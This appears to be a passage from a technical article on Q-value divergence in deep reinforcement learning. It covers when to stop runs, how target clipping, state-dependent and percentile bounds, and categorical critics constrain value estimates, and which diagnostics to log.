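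The warning may be unnecessary for networks of ordinary width. Bu and colleagues trained 24 Walker2d agents with 256 units per layer and smaller batches, at 16 updates per step. None reached the stopping limits within 40,000 steps, whereas all ten agents with the wide networks did within 30,000. They changed the actor, the critic and the batch size together, so we can't tell which change mattered.

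### Were the surviving runs healthy?

A run that stays below the stopping limits can still have absurd Q-values. Of the 33 Walker2d runs that reached step 80,000, 18 ended with |Q| at or above the lowest value at which another run had been stopped. The number of runs that count as divergent depends heavily on the threshold:

| Criterion | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the software | 31 of 64 | 11 of 32 |
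| Stopped, or \|Q\| reached 100,000 | 49 of 64 | 14 of 32 |
| Stopped, or \|Q\| reached 10,000 | 64 of 64 | 29 of 32 |

A value of 10,000 would require the walker to average about 99 m/s, so all 64 runs had badly wrong estimates at some point. Their returns support this, since the median run's best return within 80,000 steps was 449 and discounting can't increase a sum of non-negative rewards.

SAC's entropy bonus is unlikely to explain a value estimate of 10,000 for the walker. For that estimate to be correct at a sustained 10 m/s, the entropy temperature would have to be above 20, about 100 times the 0.2 in the earlier robot example.

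With layer normalisation, the Q-value estimates in Walker2d were far smaller but still implausible. None of the 32 runs with it reached the stopping limits, compared with 17 of the 32 matching runs without it. But the median run with layer normalisation had a peak |Q| of 5,190, which by the same arithmetic would require a speed of about 51 m/s.

As with the Mountain Car results, these absolute values can't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The direction of the error is even less certain on Ant, where no run at four updates per step logged a positive return.

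A growth rate is weaker evidence of overestimation than an impossible value, because correct estimates also have to grow. Suppose a network's estimates start near 1 in a task where the true values are 100. If it learns them correctly between steps 5,000 and 15,000, the average slope on a log10 scale is 0.2 per 1,000 steps. The abort threshold on Walker2d was 0.164, so the rule would stop a run that was learning the correct values.

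Fixed thresholds also depend on the scale of the reward. If a researcher multiplies every reward by 10, the ratio of the Q-values to the value bound stays the same, but the squared errors rise a hundredfold, so a harmless loss of 2 million would become 200 million and exceed the limit of 10⁸.

Large Q-values can also fall on their own. Bu and colleagues continued eight Ant runs to 200,000 steps, and four never reached the limits. In those four, |Q| peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000, then fell to between 264 and 371. It was rising again in three of them by the end.

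## Should training be forced to respect the bound?

A wrong bound used only to monitor Q-values leads to false alarms or missed overestimation. If training enforces the bound, the same error changes what the agent learns. Enforcing a correct bound can stop runaway estimates, but it can also make overestimation harder to notice.

The code can impose the bound on the training target, the network's output, or the range of returns the network can predict.

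### Clipping the training target

Let Q_min and Q_max be the lower and upper bounds. The usual method clips the estimate for the next state before adding the reward:

y = r + γ min(max(Q(s′, a′), Q_min), Q_max)

With Q_max = 100, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0, an estimate of 150 gives a target of 99 instead of 148.5.

Another version clips the whole target after adding the reward, which can erase the reward's effect. Suppose a task has rewards of −1 and 0, an upper bound of 0 and γ = 0.98, and the next state's value is estimated at 5. The unclipped target is 3.9 after a reward of −1 and 4.9 after a reward of 0, so clipping the whole target reduces both to 0. Clipping the estimate before adding the reward gives targets of −1 and 0.

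Neither version affects a Q-learning table whose initial values are within the range, because its targets then stay within the range too. In a neural network, clipping limits how far fitting errors can build up. If every fit overshoots its target by at most e, unclipped estimates can exceed the bound by up to e/(1−γ). Clipping reduces this excess to at most e, because the targets themselves can't exceed the bound. With a bound of 100, e = 1 and γ = 0.99, clipping lowers the highest possible estimate from 200 to 101.

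Clipping has no effect on overestimation below the bound. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 only every 20 steps, its estimates can level off at 55 when the correct value is 5.5, and a clip at 100 won't change any targets. A tighter limit helps if the task allows one. Kolomeytsev's convergence analysis, for example, uses clipping limits that shrink with the number of steps left.

### Hindsight replay and twelve robot tasks

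*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used target clipping to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The reward was 0 when the object was at its goal and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so it receives −1 on nearly every step and learns little.

Hindsight replay stores each transition again with a different goal, such as the place where the object ended up. A failed push towards one target then becomes a successful push towards another. DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly with this change and none without it.

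The researchers used γ = 0.98 and clipped the targets to between −50 and 0. They also bootstrapped at the end of each episode, so −50 was the correct lower bound. Their comparisons varied the replay method, the goals and the rewards, but not the clipping, so they can't show how much the clipping contributed.

Hiraoka tested target clipping separately in 2023, on four tasks with a robot arm and eight with a robotic hand. He started from the ensemble algorithm REDQ and added layer normalisation. Hindsight replay improved the agent's success rate but pushed its Q-values well outside the theoretical range, despite REDQ's safeguards against unstable estimates. Clipping the targets brought the Q-values almost entirely back inside that range.

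After 800,000 environment steps, the full method's success rate was comparable to that of the best earlier methods after 1.6 million. But the earlier methods made at most one update per environment step and used no regularisation, while Hiraoka's agent made 20 and used an ensemble and layer normalisation, so the gain in sample efficiency can't be attributed to clipping alone.

Adding target clipping to REDQ with hindsight replay improved the average return over the 12 tasks. Clipping helped most in three of the four arm tasks, where the Q-values had diverged more. In the hand tasks, most of the improvement came from hindsight replay. In the hardest hand tasks, the success rate stayed close to zero even with both hindsight replay and clipping.

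Clipping also helped agents that periodically reinitialise their networks to stay trainable. It significantly improved agents that reset only once, whose Q-values had gone furthest outside the range. For agents that reset four or nine times, sample efficiency was the same or better with clipping.

Hiraoka then simplified the targets by averaging the Q-functions instead of taking their minimum, and by removing the entropy bonus. Overall performance barely changed, and the Q-values remained about as well contained. Reducing the number of updates or the regularisation made the agent perform worse. All these comparisons used clipping, so they don't establish that clipping made the minimum unnecessary.

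Removing the entropy bonus also made 0 the correct upper bound. The similar scores suggest that the earlier mismatch did little harm.

An upper bound of 0 is unusually useful in these tasks because true values near the goal are close to it. A robot that receives −1 ten times and then stays at the goal has a return of −9.1 at γ = 0.98. Clipping at 0 leaves a gap of 9.1 for overestimation, compared with 94.5 when the bound is 100 and the true value is 5.5.

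### Limits that depend on the state and action

Adamczyk and colleagues calculate a separate upper and lower limit for each action in each state, using the agent's current estimates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the one-step target T for every state and action, averaged over the possible next states.
2. Subtract the current estimate to get the gap, Δ = T − Q.
3. Find the largest and smallest gaps, Δ_max and Δ_min.
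4. Use them to limit the optimal value:

T + γΔ_min/(1−γ) ≤ Q∗ ≤ T + γΔ_max/(1−γ)

If every estimate is 0, each target and each gap equals the reward. The upper limit is then r + γR_max/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is 99 for an action with no immediate reward, hardly better than the constant bound of 100. But once the largest gap has fallen to 0.1, an action with a target of 20 has an upper limit of 29.9.

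These limits can reveal errors that the constant bound misses. If every estimate is 50 too high in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, then every target is 49.5 too high and every gap is −0.5. The correction, γΔ/(1−γ), is −49.5, which cancels the error in the targets, so both limits equal the optimal value.

In tasks that end, Adamczyk and colleagues drop the next-state term from the formula for the final step. The largest gap must also be set to at least 0, because the terminal state has a known value of 0 and therefore a gap of 0. For example, in an episode with one action per step, rewards of 0 and then 1, and γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 0.9 and 1. If the estimates are 2.8 and 2, both gaps are −1. Using −1 as the largest gap gives the first action an upper limit of −7.2, which is below its optimal value. Using 0 gives a valid limit of 1.8.

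Adamczyk and colleagues prove that clipping to valid bounds doesn't change the values that exact updates converge to. They tested how fast tabular soft Q-learning learns in random 7-by-7 mazes where a quarter of the moves slipped sideways. When the agent knew the maze's rewards and transition probabilities, clipping to the state-dependent bounds beat the other methods, including clipping to the constant bounds, at every learning rate.

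The constant bounds had an effect in this test. The table's initial values were between −1 and 1, but the reward for each step was −1, or −0.25 at the goal. If the agent kept receiving −0.25 at the goal, the constant range at γ = 0.98 was −50 to −12.5, so every initial value was above it.

At high learning rates, the agent learned fastest if it skipped the ordinary Q-learning update whenever clipping had already changed the table. With exact bounds, it could also keep the tightest bound found so far for each action. But when it had to learn the transition probabilities from experience, doing this made the values collapse to incorrect ones.

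Enforcing the lowest of many estimated limits is risky because the estimates are noisy. If an action's optimal value is 25 and its estimated upper limit averages 30 with a standard deviation of 2, a single estimate is usually valid. But the lowest of 1,000 independent estimates averages about 23.5, and enforcing it would force the action's value too low. The agent therefore used only the current limits.

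For neural networks, the gaps come from a training batch, so a bound can be invalid if the batch omits the state with the largest gap. Adamczyk and colleagues tried both hard clipping, which replaces a target with the bound it exceeded, and soft clipping, which adds a penalty for estimates outside the bounds. On classic control tasks, clipping sometimes sped up learning, but the best form of the penalty varied by task. They left constant bounds out of these experiments, so the results don't show whether state-dependent bounds work better than constant ones in a network.

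An earlier version, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), also proposed moving a target only part of the way to the bound. It notes that the bounds generally don't become tight without entropy regularisation, which makes them less useful for ordinary Q-learning.

### Limits estimated from observed rewards

When the reward ceiling is unknown, the code can estimate limits from data. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) does this for agents that learn a model of their environment. Its targets sum rewards over five predicted steps and then use a critic's estimate, so errors in the model and the critic can combine.

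The limits were the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predicted rewards, divided by 1−γ and then smoothed with a moving average. With γ = 0.995, percentiles of −1 and 5 give limits of −200 and 1,000. The limits were based on percentiles because occasional extreme rewards would otherwise have made them very wide.

A separate run of another model-based algorithm on HalfCheetah had many extreme targets after 30,000 and 50,000 steps, even though it had few extreme rewards. This supports limiting the targets. The paper's own algorithm learned faster than its competitors on five Gymnasium tasks, but the paper includes no comparison with a version without clipping.

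Percentile limits can be wrong even when the reward predictions are perfect. If the agent earns 1 on one step in 200 and 0 on the rest, both percentiles are 0, and so are both limits. Clipping would then set every estimate beyond the five predicted steps to 0, and the agent would learn only from rewards within those steps.

The lower limit can also be wrong when episodes end early. If a walking robot's 1st-percentile reward is 0.5, the lower limit at γ = 0.995 is 100. A robot about to fall may have a true value of only 1, but clipping would raise its estimate to 100, so the estimate would no longer reflect the risk of falling.

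*B3C* (2025), which trains groups of agents together on a fixed dataset, clips the next state's estimated value at the highest episode return in the dataset, or at a multiple of it. This limit can be much tighter than R_max/(1−γ) when rewards are rare. However, a policy that combines good decisions from different episodes may earn more than any single episode did. Clipping restricts only the estimates, so the learned policy can still earn more than the limit, but its training targets may be too low.

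### Bounding what the network can output

Clipping the network's output keeps every Q-value inside the range, but it can prevent the network from learning. Suppose the upper bound is 100 and the network computes 130, which is clipped to 100. A small change to the weights leaves the clipped value at 100, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct the 130.

The same problem affects an actor network, which learns by following the critic's gradient towards better actions. If two actions have raw estimates of 110 and 130, clipping both to 100 leaves the actor with no gradient to follow. Kubo and colleagues therefore clipped only the target critics and left the critic that trains the actor unclipped.

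A smooth output avoids a completely flat region. For example, the network can compute a number z and convert it to

Q = Q_min + (Q_max − Q_min)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sigmoid output scaled to the range between the bounds always stays within them, but its slope is about 25 times smaller at 99 percent of the range than in the middle. An estimate that has wrongly risen close to the upper bound may therefore take a long time to fall.

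Categorical critics build the bound into the network in another way. C51, introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), predicts the probabilities of 51 evenly spaced returns, called atoms, between V_min and V_max. The Q-value is the average of the atoms weighted by their probabilities, so it can't leave the range.

To form a target, the algorithm multiplies each atom by γ and adds the reward. It then clips the result to the range and splits the atom's probability between the two atoms nearest the result, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. With a range from 0 to 100, the atoms are 2 apart. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 moves the atom at 50 to 50.5, so three quarters of its probability goes to 50 and one quarter to 52.

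If the range ends at the true value bound, the reward and discount can't push an atom past the end. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 100, and a reward of 1 moves the atom at 100 to 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. But if V_max is 10, the same reward moves the top atom to 10.9, and clipping brings it back to 10. Two actions worth 12 and 15 could then both have estimates near 10, and the agent might not learn which is better.

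The survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that this clipping prevents unbounded growth and leaves open whether C51 needs a target network. A wide range makes small differences between returns harder to represent, since 51 atoms spread from 0 to 1,000 are 20 apart. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that concentrating the atoms around the true range of returns should improve performance.

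Researchers therefore often choose narrower ranges by hand. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises C51 because the range often has to change with the size of a task's rewards. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a C51 critic inside soft actor-critic, with a separate range for each task. SimbaV2 and BRC, two algorithms described in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also use categorical critics with fixed ranges.

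*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the endpoints learnable, because early and final policies can have very different returns. This worked about as well as a fixed range on most of its continuous-control tasks and clearly better on a few. A learned range can follow the returns more closely, but it no longer guarantees that estimates stay below the theoretical bound.

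### Stable but wrong values

The best argument for clipping is that if the upper bound is correct and a target's average is above it, lowering that average to the bound always brings it closer to the true value. But a target at the bound can still be badly wrong, and clipping may remove the growth in Q-values that would have alerted the researcher to the error.

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, updating only the first state at γ = 0.9 makes the estimates w and 2w grow without limit, although both true values are 0. If the next state's estimate is clipped at 10, the bound for a reward ceiling of 1, the target can't exceed 9, so w settles at 9 and the estimates are 9 and 18. Clipping stops the divergence but leaves both estimates too high, and the second is still above the bound because training never updates the second state.

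Clipping can also erase useful differences between actions. Inflated estimates can still rank actions correctly, as they apparently did for some agents in the 2018 Atari study. If two actions earn equal rewards but lead to states estimated at 1,000 and 998, clipping both estimates at 100 gives the actions equal targets. Turning on clipping after values have inflated could therefore make an agent worse. Clipping from the start may prevent the inflation, but estimates that reach the bound will still lose their ranking.

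Even with a correct bound, clipping noisy estimates can make their average too low. A robot that stays at its goal has a true value of 0, so unbiased noise puts half of its estimates above the upper bound. Clipping removes only the positive errors, so if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the clipped estimates average −0.4. Bootstrapping then lowers the average further, until few estimates are high enough to be clipped. At γ = 0.98, the average settles near −1.5 if the errors in successive targets are independent. This is a small error in a range of −50 to 0, and it may offset some maximisation bias.

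An incorrect bound can do much more damage. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a positive reward for completing a task and a negative reward, r_live, on every other step. The lower bound should be r_live/(1−γ), but the paper prints it as (1−γ)r_live. With r_live = −1 and γ = 0.99, the correct bound is −100 and the printed one is −0.01.

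On their physical robot, success earned a reward of 100. If we ignore their extra exploration reward, an action followed by k steps at −1 each and then success is worth 200γᵏ − 100, which is negative when success is 69 or more steps away. Code that followed the printed formula would raise all these negative values to −0.01. An action worth −10.5 because success is 80 steps away would then get the same value as an action that never leads to success and is worth −100.

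Shorter tasks could still work because their values are positive. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues found that clipping and more frequent replay of demonstrations helped the robot stack blocks and move a can. We can't tell from these results whether the error was only in the paper or also in the code.

### What to log when clipping is on

A researcher who clips targets should keep recording the network's raw Q-values. In the two-state example, the clipped estimate is 10, but the raw estimate of 18 gives a ratio of 1.8 and reveals the problem. The following measurements help to show how much clipping affects training:

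- **Fraction clipped:** the share of targets changed at the upper limit and, separately, at the lower limit.
- **Amount removed:** the average and largest difference between the clipped and unclipped targets.
- **Location:** the states, actions and rewards that most often lead to clipping.
- **Current limits:** their values over time, if the code estimates or adjusts them.

The fraction of targets that clipping changes and the average size of the change are most useful together. If clipping changes 64 of the 256 targets in a batch by an average of 0.2, the estimates may be noisy near a correct bound. If it changes the same 64 targets by an average of 40, the network's values are badly inflated or the bound is wrong. In goal-reaching tasks, frequent small changes near the goal are normal because the true values there are close to 0.

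If a categorical critic's range ends at the value bound, its normalised maximum Q can't exceed 1. The researcher can instead record how much probability the network assigns to the highest atom and how much target probability falls outside the range before clipping. A growing share at the highest atom means either that the agent is approaching the largest possible return or that its estimates are saturating. Comparing the Q-values with actual returns can distinguish the two.

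It also helps to train a few seeds without clipping. If their Q-values stay inside the range and their scores are similar to those of the clipped agents, clipping is probably unnecessary. If their Q-values go far past the bound, the clipped agents may have the same underlying fault, even when their own curves look stable.
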